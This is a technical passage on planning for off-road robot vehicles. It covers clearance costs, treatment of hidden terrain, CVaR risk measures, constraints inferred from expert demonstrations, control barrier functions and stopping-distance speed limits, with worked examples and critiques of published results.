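### Clearance as a cost that fades with distance

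A common choice is to add a cost around each obstacle that falls with the distance $d$:

$$c(d) = A\,e^{-d/\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the cost at contact, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the cost fades. Suppose a tree stands halfway along a 20-metre run and each metre of driving costs 1. Passing the tree at distance $d$ makes the route about $d^2/10$ metres longer. To keep the arithmetic short, we charge the clearance cost once, at the closest point. The best distance is then the one where a little more clearance costs as much as it saves:

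$$\frac{d}{5} = \frac{A}{\lambda}\,e^{-d/\lambda}.$$

If the expert passes at 2 metres, the right-hand side equals 0.4 at $d = 2$. This gives one equation in two unknowns, $A$ and $\lambda$, so we need a second drive. On a 60-metre run, the same swerve adds only $d^2/30$ metres and she passes at 3 metres, so the right-hand side equals 0.2 at $d = 3$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $e^{1/\lambda} = 2$, so $\lambda$ is 1.44 metres, $A$ is 2.3, and the cost halves with every metre.

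The fit also makes touching the tree cost the same as driving 2.3 metres, which is absurdly low. Both passes stayed at least 2 metres from the tree, so they contain no information about contact. A collision needs its own cost, taken from one of the sources in the previous section.

Clearance is much easier to learn than the cost of a crash because every drive past an obstacle provides evidence. *Composite Safety Potential Field for Highway Driving Risk Assessment* (Zuo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the perceived-closeness part of its model on the spacing that drivers keep in public recordings of highway traffic. It avoids accident data because crashes and near misses are rare and crash patterns differ between regions and periods.

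A cost fitted to the expert's spacing in open ground can still be wrong for narrow places. Suppose a small robot using the cost above reaches an alley 10 metres long and 2 metres wide. Along the middle it is 1 metre from each wall, where the fitted cost is 1.15. If each wall adds this to the base cost of 1 per metre, the alley costs 33, and the robot prefers any open route shorter than 33 metres. The expert drives through the alley when the open route is only 15 metres, which implies that a wall 1 metre away costs her at most 0.25 per metre. The fitted cost is too high because, in the open, keeping further from walls added almost nothing to her route, so she left more room than she needed.

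She probably also drove more slowly in the alley. *Fine-Grained Driving Behavior Prediction via Context-Aware Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem on residential roads, where a precise model fails when driving strategies vary with road width, weather, time of day or traffic direction. Engineers can record drives in both kinds of place and add the free width as a feature, or make clearance depend on speed. In *Identification of Personalized Potential Field and Its Application to Obstacle Avoidance*, Sato, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2017) fitted functions that describe path and speed together for drivers passing a parked car, with separate parameters for each driver.

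*Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023) uses a cost for lane changes that depends on both distance and speed. Apart from a factor for direction, the cost of being near a car ahead is $e^{-d^2/(t^2v^2)}$, where $d$ is the distance to that car, $v$ is the driver's own speed and $t$ is a fixed time. Halving both speed and distance therefore leaves the cost unchanged. The cost also depends on how erratically the other car moves. A standard prediction model forecasts the car's position, and the larger its recent error, the shorter the distance used in the cost. Over 163 test lane changes, this adjustment brought the planned paths about 6% closer to the human ones on average, with improvements ranging from 1% to 14% across seven sets of recordings. Drivers do seem to leave more room for cars they can't predict, but the effect is modest.

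A convolutional network can learn clearance without a formula by spreading cost from an obstacle to nearby cells. A layer with 3-by-3 weights reaches one cell in each direction, so on a map with half-metre cells the network needs at least four such layers to give a 2-metre clearance. The network can put a wide band of cost around a wall and none around grass, which the fixed padding in the hand-written cost near Pittsburgh could not do.

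If the planner's padding was left out of training, the robot adds it on top of the learned clearance and may avoid gaps that the expert used. During training, Triest and colleagues' (2026) software can count a visit for every cell under the vehicle's body, on both the expert's path and the planned path.

### What a hidden cell should cost

Suppose a hedge hides the ground just past a bend. The tight path around the bend takes 10 steps, 4 of them through hidden cells. The wide path takes 13 steps, all through cells the robot can see are free. Entering a free cell costs 1 and entering a blocked one costs 100.

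| Treatment of a hidden cell | Cost of the cell | Cost of the tight line | Line taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 10 | tight |
| Blocked | 100 | 406 | wide |
| Blocked with probability 0.5 | 50.5 | 208 | wide |
| Blocked with probability 0.1 | 10.9 | 49.6 | wide |
| Own feature with learned price $w$ | $w$ | $6 + 4w$ | tight if $w < 1.75$ |

If the robot treats hidden ground as free, it goes round the bend as if nothing could be there. Treating that ground as blocked is safe here, but it makes the robot stop at every bend and crest where it can't take a wide line.

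*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) marks hidden cells with an occupancy probability of 0.5. With a collision cost of 100, this has nearly the same effect as treating the cells as blocked. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) assumes a probability of 0.1 that a hidden vehicle is present, so that the car does not drive too cautiously. That probability is for one vehicle anywhere in the hidden area. If an engineer assigns 0.1 to each of the four cells and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one is blocked rises to 34%. In this example, the robot takes the tight line only if the probability per cell is below 0.8%.

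The engineer can learn the cost of an unknown cell from the demonstrations instead of choosing a probability. One of the twelve map features that Triest and colleagues used in 2023 marks cells without lidar points as unknown. Training moves the cost of an unknown cell below 1.75 if the expert takes the tight line and above 1.75 if she takes the wide one.

Cells lack points for different reasons. On a flat trail 35 metres ahead, the laser beams may be so far apart that they miss some cells, which the expert drives over anyway. A ditch hidden behind a crest also has no points. If most of the unknown cells on the expert's path are harmless, a linear cost function learns to assign a low cost to both kinds. Separate features for hidden cells and cells that the beams merely missed would let training assign them different costs. A network can learn the distinction from the surrounding cells, provided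 the demonstrations include both kinds.

Even if the expert consistently drives wide of the hedge, her reason is ambiguous. She may dislike hidden ground, want clearance from the hedge, or be moving out to see around it. Drives past a waist-high hedge would help to separate these explanations, because she would want the same clearance but could see over the top.

Another approach is to predict what the hidden cells contain, which for static terrain means inpainting. In Triest and colleagues' 2026 trial, the vehicle had to turn towards a waypoint about 150 metres to its left, with unseen vegetation in between. The version without inpainting gave this ground a low cost, drove in and got stuck in a dead end. The versions with inpainting predicted a high cost from the surroundings and took a longer route on the trail.

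In moving traffic, other people's behaviour can improve the robot's prediction of what is in a hidden area. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* makes this estimate from how visible drivers behave, since a driver further ahead may see what the robot cannot. If that driver brakes for no reason the robot can see, a hidden pedestrian becomes more likely.

### How people drive past blind corners

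At a blind corner, people change their speed as well as their path. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment* (2018) describes a driver turning left beside a tall building. The driver leans forward, edges the car out to see the oncoming traffic, and turns only after confirming a gap.

Slowing down shortens the distance a driver needs to stop if a pedestrian steps out. A driver who reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 11.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only 3 metres from 4 metres per second.

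Few studies have fitted a cost to this behaviour. *Modeling risk anticipation and defensive driving on residential roads* (Shimosaka, Kaneko and Nishi, 2014) applies IRL to recorded driving over more than 20 kilometres of residential roads, where pedestrians who run out suddenly are a main cause of accidents. Careful drivers slow down well before corners and barrier lines, so the learned reward includes features for both, along with speed limits. Shimosaka, Kaneko and Nishi report that the learned reward predicted drivers' manoeuvres accurately over long stretches. They also fitted models to expert and inexperienced drivers and found these useful for identifying what drivers respond to when they anticipate risk.

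This is good evidence that drivers act as if corners had a cost, but weaker evidence about hidden space, because a feature that marks a corner does not measure how much space the corner hides. An open corner and a blind one would get the same cost unless another feature distinguished them. *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (2018) addresses hidden space more directly. It uses simulated hazards of different sizes and positions to study how a car could learn from people to steer wider or slow down near a hidden area before anything emerges.

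The demonstrations must also show caution when no hazard appears. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a scripted expert slows to 4 metres per second before the car's front bumper reaches the object that blocks the view, whether or not a pedestrian is behind it. The paired runs are identical until the pedestrian appears, so a learner can link the slowing only to the blocked view. A privileged expert, which knows what is behind the object, would slow only where a hazard was hidden, and the learner would infer that most hidden ground is harmless.

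Two studies of hand-designed planners show how caution about unseen space can help and how much time it can add. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian emerged from between parked cars and the planner detected them at 6.5 metres. By then, a planner that tracked hidden areas had cut its speed by 65%, and it came to a brief stop. The same planner without this tracking had to swerve. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) compares a controller that accounts for limited visibility with a "prescient" one, the informed reference. With 400 sampled paths per plan, the cautious controller took 13.3 seconds to reach its goal off-road, against 12.2 for the prescient one, and 12.8 seconds in an alleyway, against 12.5. With more samples, the gaps grew to 12% off-road and 7% in the alleyway.

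An ordinary costmap can encourage a robot to take a blind corner wide, but not to slow down. The speed map in TravSUITE could encourage it to slow down. The map stores a distribution of speeds, so an engineer can also make the vehicle more careful by choosing a lower quantile.

### Means and tails

The planner needs a single cost for each cell, but predictions for hidden or unfamiliar cells are uncertain. Suppose five equally credible predictions for one cell are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, while all five predictions for another cell are 4. The means are 3 and 4, so planning with the mean favors the uncertain cell.

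Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at the expensive end of the distribution instead. For a continuous distribution of costs $Z$ and a level $\nu$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{CVaR}_\nu(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \ge v_\nu(Z)\big],$$

where $v_\nu(Z)$ is the cost that a share $\nu$ of the outcomes do not exceed. At $\nu = 0$, CVaR is the mean. At $\nu = 0.8$, it is the average of the worst fifth, which is 9 for the uncertain cell and 4 for the constant one. The planner now prefers the constant cell. The preference switches at $\nu = 1/3$, where both cells come to 4.

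Triest and colleagues (2023) also use negative levels, which average the lowest-cost part of the distribution, so $\nu = -0.9$ gives the average of the lowest tenth. The integral printed in their paper for positive levels lacks a division by $1 - \nu$. If implemented as printed, it would turn the constant cost of 4 into 0.8 at $\nu = 0.8$. Raising the level would then reduce the weight of terrain relative to distance to the goal, and the vehicle could take more risk when the engineer intended it to take less.

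### Where the distribution comes from

The 2023 system gets its distribution from an ensemble of sixteen networks. At each training step, the software picks one network at random, plans on its costmap and updates only that network. On the vehicle, all sixteen produce a costmap, and the software computes the CVaR of each cell. At $\nu = 0.9$, the CVaR averages the worst tenth of the predictions, which is only 1.6 networks, so one or two unusual networks determine the cost.

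Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble measures how poorly the training data constrain the cost. The networks learn similar costs where many demonstrations cross similar terrain. Their costs can differ widely in cells that neither the expert nor the planner visited during training, so the planner can treat disagreement as a warning about those cells.

Disagreement among the networks does not reveal errors that they all share. All sixteen learn from the same drivers and the same twelve features, so if those features cannot distinguish a stump from a bush, the networks may agree on a cost that is wrong for the stump. The close agreement among the linear functions in 2023 shows that the data constrained them tightly, but it does not show that their costs were right.

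Disagreement within an ensemble also doesn't capture randomness in the environment, such as a crest that hides a drop one time in ten. With enough data, all sixteen networks learn the same average cost, so their disagreement vanishes even though the risk of a drop remains.

TravSUITE uses one network that predicts a probability for each of several fixed cost levels in every cell. In principle, the network can represent the one drop in ten, but this is difficult to learn from the training signal. If the training planner uses the mean cost, a cell that always costs 3 and a cell that costs 1 four times in five and 11 otherwise produce the same plans and gradient. The demonstrations then determine the mean cost but not the spread, which depends on the network's starting weights and how it generalises. Triest and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimate as rudimentary.

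Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn the spread as well. They treat the reward as random and compare the whole distribution of total rewards under the expert's behaviour with the distribution under the learner's. The ordering they use is first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it has no greater probability of falling at or below that threshold. With $F_E$ and $F_\pi$ for the cumulative distributions of the expert's and the learner's totals, training reduces

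$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big[F_E(z) - F_\pi(z)\big]_+ \, dz,$$

which adds up the places where the expert fails to dominate. Two rewards with equal means and different tails can now give different losses. Wu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems, animal behaviour and simulated robot control, but not on navigation maps. They also chose the learner's attitude to risk in advance, usually a CVaR over the worst 5%.

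### Adding up risk along a path

Planners add up cell costs, but the CVaR of a path is not generally the sum of the CVaRs of its cells. Suppose each of two cells has five equally likely costs of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9. Each cell's worst-fifth CVaR is 9, so the two add up to 18. If the cells are independent, there are 25 equally likely pairs of costs, and the worst five total 18, 11, 11, 11 and 11, so the CVaR of the two-cell path is 12.4. The sum of 18 is right only if both cells are at their worst together, as they would be if both contained the same kind of grass and the uncertainty were about whether that grass is passable.

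For a fixed map, the sum of the cells' CVaRs is never less than the CVaR of the path's total cost, because CVaR is subadditive. But the sum can be too high, so the robot may refuse a long path across many slightly uncertain cells that are unlikely to all be costly at once.

A planner that accounts for future observations can instead underestimate risk. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of each step and takes the expected value over what the robot may observe later. Existing POMDP planners can then handle risk with only a change to the cost, but they can underestimate the risk of a path when the costs of its steps are strongly correlated.

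For example, suppose ten cells of grass all cost 1 with probability 0.8 and all cost 9 otherwise, and the robot learns the true cost in the first cell. In the worst fifth of outcomes, crossing the grass costs 90. The method assigns a cost of 9 to the first cell. The robot will know the cost of the other nine cells before it enters them, so the method assigns them their expected total, $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 81 = 23.4$. This gives a total of 32.4, about a third of the 90.

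### The expert's own attitude to risk

Demonstrations reflect the expert's caution as well as her costs. Suppose an expert has a collision cost of 21 and judges routes by their mean cost over the worst fifth of outcomes (CVaR). In the two-route example, if the hidden cell has a 0.1 probability of being blocked, the short route costs 24 when it is blocked and 4 when it is clear. The short route's mean cost is 6, below the long route's 7. But the cell is blocked in half of the worst fifth of outcomes, so the short route's CVaR is 14 and she takes the long route. A learning algorithm that models her as minimising mean cost infers a collision cost of at least 31.

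If the engineer then applies CVaR at the same level, the robot counts the expert's caution twice. With a collision cost of 31, it assigns the short route a cost of 19 and accepts detours of up to 19 moves, where the expert would have accepted up to 14.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) infer the expert's cost and attitude to risk together. They assume that the expert uses a coherent risk measure, a class that includes both the mean and CVaR. Any such measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at $\nu = 0.6$ in the five-outcome cell, the set allows each outcome's probability to rise from 0.2 to at most 0.5. The expected cost is highest with 0.5 on the cost of 9 and 0.5 on costs of 2, which gives 5.5. The learner must infer the expert's set as well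 as her cost weights.

Ten people drove a simulated car behind an erratic leader and had to stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader picked a manoeuvre at random, braking with probability 0.3. The models learned from one minute of each person's driving and predicted another minute. Compared with a model that assumed people minimise expected cost, the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted following distance for all ten drivers, by an average of 10.6% and a range of 2.6% to 22%. The largest reduction was for a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths back. That driver's behaviour was consistent with the leader braking with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85.

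For this driver, Singh and colleagues call the cost weights in the two models extremely similar and conclude that adjusting weights cannot replace a model of risk. Three of the four weights they compare are close, but the weight on getting too near the leader nearly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.092, so part of the improvement may come from the change in weights. Nobody told the participants the probabilities, so the cautious driver may have feared a crash unusually strongly or may have thought that the leader braked more often than it did. The distinction hardly matters for predicting that driver, but a robot with its own estimate of the probabilities should copy only the driver's fear of a crash.

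### Choosing the level

In 2023, Triest and colleagues called the choice of CVaR level an open problem because it seems to depend on speed, surroundings and the operator's preferences. The level is still largely chosen by tuning. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) note that existing systems usually train with a fixed or random level, then adjust it with hand-tuned settings or sensor signals. Their method trains on many weightings of good and bad outcomes and optimizes for the worst of those weightings.

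TravSUITE adjusts the level $\nu$ while driving, raising it by a small step above a set speed and reducing it below a second, lower speed. Reducing $\nu$ makes the planning less cautious, so a vehicle that is making little progress can push through vegetation. In the trial, $\nu$ stayed at its maximum of 0.8 for most of the course and fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 in a few places with dense vegetation. The rule has a weakness at blind corners, where slowing down as a precaution would cause the software to reduce $\nu$ and plan less cautiously.

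### Two trials on an all-terrain vehicle

The 2023 trial near Pittsburgh compared a hand-written cost with the learned cost at three CVaR levels, $\nu = -0.9$, $0$ and $0.9$. The 57% reduction in interventions reported in the paper's abstract is the drop from seven to three at $\nu = 0$, where the planner uses the plain mean of the ensemble. At the other two levels, the reduction was 43%. The trial supports learning the cost from demonstrations, but it does not show that CVaR made the vehicle safer.

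The level changed how the vehicle drove. At 0.9, it went around a patch of grass about 25 centimetres high that the baseline and some other settings drove over. It covered 1,592 metres on its own at that level, compared with 1,498 at level 0. At −0.9, it cut through taller grass. Caution could cause interventions as well as prevent them, because the safety driver also had to intervene when the vehicle missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres.

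The 2026 trial of TravSUITE used a course of about 1.4 kilometres in the snow, with on-trail and off-trail stretches, vegetation and man-made obstacles. Each version drove the course once. The safety operator intervened only when a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. Every collision also counts as an intervention.

| Version | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Average speed | Top speed |
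|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |
| Full system without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| TerrainNet formula, tuned on demonstrations | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| Small network without inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |

According to the abstract, inpainting and risk estimation together reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased speed by 5%. The results in the table give 80% only when comparing the full system with CVaR to the small network without inpainting, and only if collisions are added to interventions, so that errors fall from five to one. This counts one event twice, because every collision is already included in the interventions. Without the double counting, errors fell from four to one, or 75%. The 5% matches the increase in top speed between these two versions, while average speed rose by 3.7%.

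Comparing the full system with and without CVaR isolates the effect of CVaR. With CVaR, interventions fell from two to one, collisions fell from two to none, and average speed fell by 6%. If both versions had the same risk of collision, two collisions would still have a one-in-four chance of both happening in the run without CVaR. The tuned TerrainNet formula also needed one intervention, for a collision, and was 16% faster than the version with CVaR.

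The traffic cones on the trail are more informative than these totals because both versions of the full system encountered them with the same trained network. The version using the mean cost planned a path through the cones, while the version using CVaR assigned them a high enough cost that the vehicle left the trail and went around them through the grass.

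## Hard safety limits alongside the learned cost

The planner took the vehicle around the traffic cones because that route had a lower learned cost. If the detour had been long enough, or the predicted cost of the cones slightly lower, it would have driven through them. Engineers therefore add limits that the planner must not break, however much distance it would save. Researchers can infer some limits from demonstrations, but robots that plan with inferred limits still break the true ones too often. Collision checks and stopping distances, which an engineer can specify directly, are more dependable.

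### What a price cannot rule out

In the two-route example, the short route costs $4 + p(l-1)$ and the long route costs 7. Even with a collision cost $l$ of 1,000, the robot takes the short route if $p$ in its map is below 0.003. If the detour takes more than 1,003 moves, the robot drives into the obstacle even when it is in plain view.

Raising $l$ too far, however, lets slight noise in the map outweigh every difference in cost between trail, gravel and grass. With $l$ at a million, a cell with an occupancy probability of 0.0001 costs about 100 more than a clear one.

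A constraint removes a path from the comparison altogether:

$$\min_\tau C(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(m_j = 1) \le \delta \ \text{ for every cell } j \text{ on } \tau.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the robot can't enter a cell that has a 0.02 probability of being blocked, however long the detour. The constraint doesn't protect against a rock to which the map assigns a probability of only 0.005. A limit per cell also lets risk build up along a path. If a path crosses a hundred independent cells at 0.009 each, the chance that at least one is blocked is 60%. Djeumou and colleagues avoid this by limiting the probability of breaking a temporal-logic rule over the whole run.

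### Inferring forbidden ground from shortcuts not taken

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the expert's cost function is known and that the expert took the lowest-cost permitted path. Any lower-cost path that the vehicle could have driven to the same goal must then break a rule. Their algorithm samples such paths and looks for a map in which every cell the expert crossed is allowed and every sampled path contains at least one forbidden cell.

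On a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are $2^{25}$ possible maps, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 of them, and adding the lower-cost paths leaves 3. More demonstrations could not distinguish between these three, because no shortcut passes through just one of the two cells still uncertain.

The method can prove that the outer layer of a region is forbidden, but not the interior, because any path to the interior must also cross that layer. The layer is as deep as the distance the vehicle travels in one time step. A complete outer layer would keep a robot out, but the proven part often has gaps along straight edges.

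Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible constraints by how well they explain the demonstrations. They use the maximum entropy model, in which $Z$ now sums only over permitted paths. Forbidding a state removes paths from $Z$, which makes the remaining paths more probable, including the expert's. The algorithm has five steps:

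1. Compute the distribution over paths for the known cost, with no unknown constraints.
2. For each candidate, which is a single state, control or feature, compute the share of paths that would touch it.
3. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
4. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share, and recompute the distribution.
5. Repeat until another constraint hardly improves the match between predicted and recorded paths.

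If the learner assumes that the hidden cell in the two-route example is free, the model gives the short route a probability of 0.95. Suppose the expert always takes the long route. Forbidding any one cell that lies only on the short route raises the probability of her choice from 0.05 to 1. Each of those cells raises it by the same amount, so the learner can't tell from her choice which one is blocked.

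Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the goal would rarely make even without the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden.

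The third step is fragile because one careless drive across a forbidden cell permanently rules out that cell as a constraint. The original method also assumes that the outcome of each control is certain. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and estimates the expert's risk tolerance at the same time.

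### Neural constraints

Checking candidate constraints one at a time is impractical when states are continuous. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik et al. (2020) instead train a network $\zeta(x,u)$ to output a value near 1 for permitted moves and near 0 for forbidden ones. In their illustration, a lion sits on the lower of two bridges. The simulator has no lion, so a policy trained in it takes the lower bridge, while the expert takes the longer route over the upper one.

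The algorithm first trains a policy by reinforcement learning under the current constraint. It then updates the network to lower $\zeta$ where the policy goes and the expert does not, and repeats both steps. A penalty keeps $\zeta$ close to 1 elsewhere, so the constraint forbids as little as possible.

Anwar and colleagues aim for a hard constraint, but the network's output never reaches exactly 1, so no policy could meet a budget of zero violations. They therefore allow a very small expected amount of violation, which means the policy can still enter forbidden ground occasionally.

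Training such a policy usually requires trial and error, which is dangerous on a real vehicle. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this with CF-KKT. They fit a model of the robot's motion to the expert's recordings, then use it to simulate small variations on her controls. If a variation would have earned more reward than she did, they assume it broke a rule and train the constraint network to reject it. CF-KKT uses the same reasoning as Chou and colleagues' method but doesn't require known dynamics.

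In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. The table gives the share of time steps that a robot spent on forbidden ground when it planned with each map.

| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
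| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

CF-KKT is a clear improvement, but the robot still spends 4 to 9% of its time on forbidden ground, so the limit is not a hard one. The last column shows that violations also occur with the true map, because the controller following the planned path sometimes cut corners. A planner therefore needs some padding around any limit.

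*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines expected reward and an assessment of each state's safety in a single value. This allows high-reward paths with potentially unsafe steps, so it brings back the trade-off between reward and safety that a constraint is meant to remove.

### Forbidden or merely expensive

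Constraint inference depends on knowing what the expert was trying to minimise. At the fork in the first section, the straight route takes ten steps, six of them through grass, and the trail takes sixteen. Suppose each step costs the expert 3 on grass and 1 elsewhere. The straight route then costs 22 and the trail 16, so she takes the trail. A learner that assumes she minimises distance will treat the straight route as a shortcut she refused and conclude it contains a forbidden cell. If the learner forbids grass as a feature, the robot treats grass as a wall, as the hand-written cost did near Pittsburgh. With the right cost for grass, the straight route costs more than the trail, so the learner infers no constraint from her choice.

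More demonstrations can rule out a hard constraint but can't prove that one exists. If the expert drives through grass even once, grass is allowed. If she never enters it, and her longest detour around it added 200 steps, a high enough finite cost explains her driving as well as a ban does.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Algorithms therefore generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints, for example by penalizing the set's size, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Preferring the smallest set is a convention and adds no evidence about the expert. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) instead learns constraints with different costs,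 which can be traded off against the reward and so are not hard limits.

One CF-KKT experiment shows how much the assumed reward matters. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with one that a network had learned on five simulated locomotion tasks, and violations rose on every task, by factors of 1.9 to 5.8. Adding a training term that matches the gradients of the true reward reduced the violations, and the paper concludes that the method can still work with a learned reward. However, an engineer who had to learn the reward would not have those gradients.

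It may be better to learn the cost first, as Scobee and Sastry did in their experiment with the volunteers. They fitted a cost to people crossing the empty floor, then held it fixed while they looked for the obstacle. An engineer could similarly learn terrain costs on open ground before inferring constraints at a cluttered site.

A further error can arise when the expert sees only part of the map. Suppose she drives into a dead end, backs out and reaches the goal by a long route because a hedge hid a shorter one that was open. A method that assumes she knew the whole map will conclude that the shorter route is forbidden. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, assume instead that she always follows the shortest path given the obstacles she has seen so far. They search for obstacle layouts that would explain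 each leg of her route. If they can show that no such layout leaves a new path free, that path is certainly unsafe.

Tests in a simulated house checked 100 new paths at a time against a single demonstration. On average, the method classified 64 as certainly unsafe and 14 as possibly safe, and left 22 undecided. About 5 of the 14 were actually safe. A slow robot that can back up could try the 14 in turn, but a fast vehicle could not. The method also assumes a flat world, a point-sized robot and an expert who can see perfectly in every direction.

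Learned constraints can also depend on the expert's vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. A good driver will therefore never be heading for a wall at that speed from 10 metres away, and a constraint fitted to her driving may forbid that state as well as the wall itself. With brakes twice as strong, the vehicle could stop in 6.25 metres and the state would be safe. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which no policy can prevent a collision under worst-case disturbances. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) makes the connection in its title. Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints transfer to agents with different bodies, but we should expect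 this only where the constraint doesn't depend on what the body can do.

### Barrier functions learned from safe driving

A control barrier function $B(x)$ is positive in states that the vehicle may occupy and negative outside them. The vehicle may approach the boundary, but $B$ must not fall too quickly. If $F(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes under control $u$, every state in the region needs at least one available control for which

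$$\nabla B(x) \cdot F(x,u) \ge -\rho\, B(x),$$

where $\rho$ is a positive constant. At the boundary $B = 0$, so $B$ may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts inside and always uses such controls stays inside.

Suppose a slow robot sets its speed directly and must stay half a metre from a wall. With $d$ as the distance to the wall, $B = d - 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$ per second, the condition limits its speed towards the wall to $d - 0.5$ metres per second. At 3 metres from the wall, the limit is 2.5 metres per second. If the planner commands a speed of 4 metres per second towards the wall, a filter replaces that command with the closest permitted one.

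It is hard to find a valid $B$ for a complicated vehicle. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit one to safe driving under three requirements:

- $B$ is clearly positive at recorded states well inside the region that the data cover.
- $B$ is clearly negative at sampled points in a band around that region, where nobody has to drive.
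- At every recorded state, the expert's own control satisfies the barrier condition with a margin $\gamma$ to spare.

The guarantee extends to states between the recordings because the condition varies smoothly. Suppose the margin by which the condition holds changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every state in the region lies within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded one and $\varepsilon \le \gamma/L$, the condition holds throughout the region. In a two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues used $\varepsilon \approx 0.017$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, so $L$ could be at most about 0.6.

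Dense coverage takes a lot of data. If a region is 60 times as wide as the spacing between recordings, covering two dimensions takes about 3,600 points, and covering four (two for position, plus heading and speed) takes about 13 million. Covering expert driving takes fewer because it stays in a small part of the space. The proof also requires known dynamics, a known state and a bound on $L$. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues know of no general way to bound how fast the gradient changes except sampling, which weakens the guarantee.

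An engineer also has to supply the geometric definition of safety, such as a minimum distance between vehicles. The method learns how to stay safe under that definition, but it does not learn whether grass is passable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adds constraint inference, which requires a known reward. If the dynamics are known, an engineer can also compute a safe region without demonstrations. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) pairs such a region with a controller that respects the vehicle's control limits.

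Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the approach to imperfect sensing and test it with camera images in CARLA. Their method requires a model of how the state produces the measurements, with a bound on the model's error. If the measured distance to the wall can be wrong by 0.5 metres, the robot above has to subtract 0.5 from $d$, which lowers its speed limit at 3 metres to 2 metres per second. Nobody can give a similar bound for a ditch that the lidar missed entirely.

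### Stopping within the space seen to be free

The simplest protection against hidden obstacles is to drive slowly enough to stop before reaching them. Let $d$ now be the length of free space that the robot can see along its path, $a$ its braking deceleration and $t_r$ the delay before the brakes act. The vehicle can stop in time if

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v \le a\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t_r\right).$$

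If a vehicle has 10 metres of visible free space, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and has a delay of 0.5 seconds, its speed limit is about 7.2 metres per second. At that speed, it covers 3.6 metres during the delay and 6.4 metres while braking.

| Visible free space | Braking | Delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 7.2 m/s |
| 20 m | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10.8 m/s |
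| 5 m | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 4.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 5.4 m/s |
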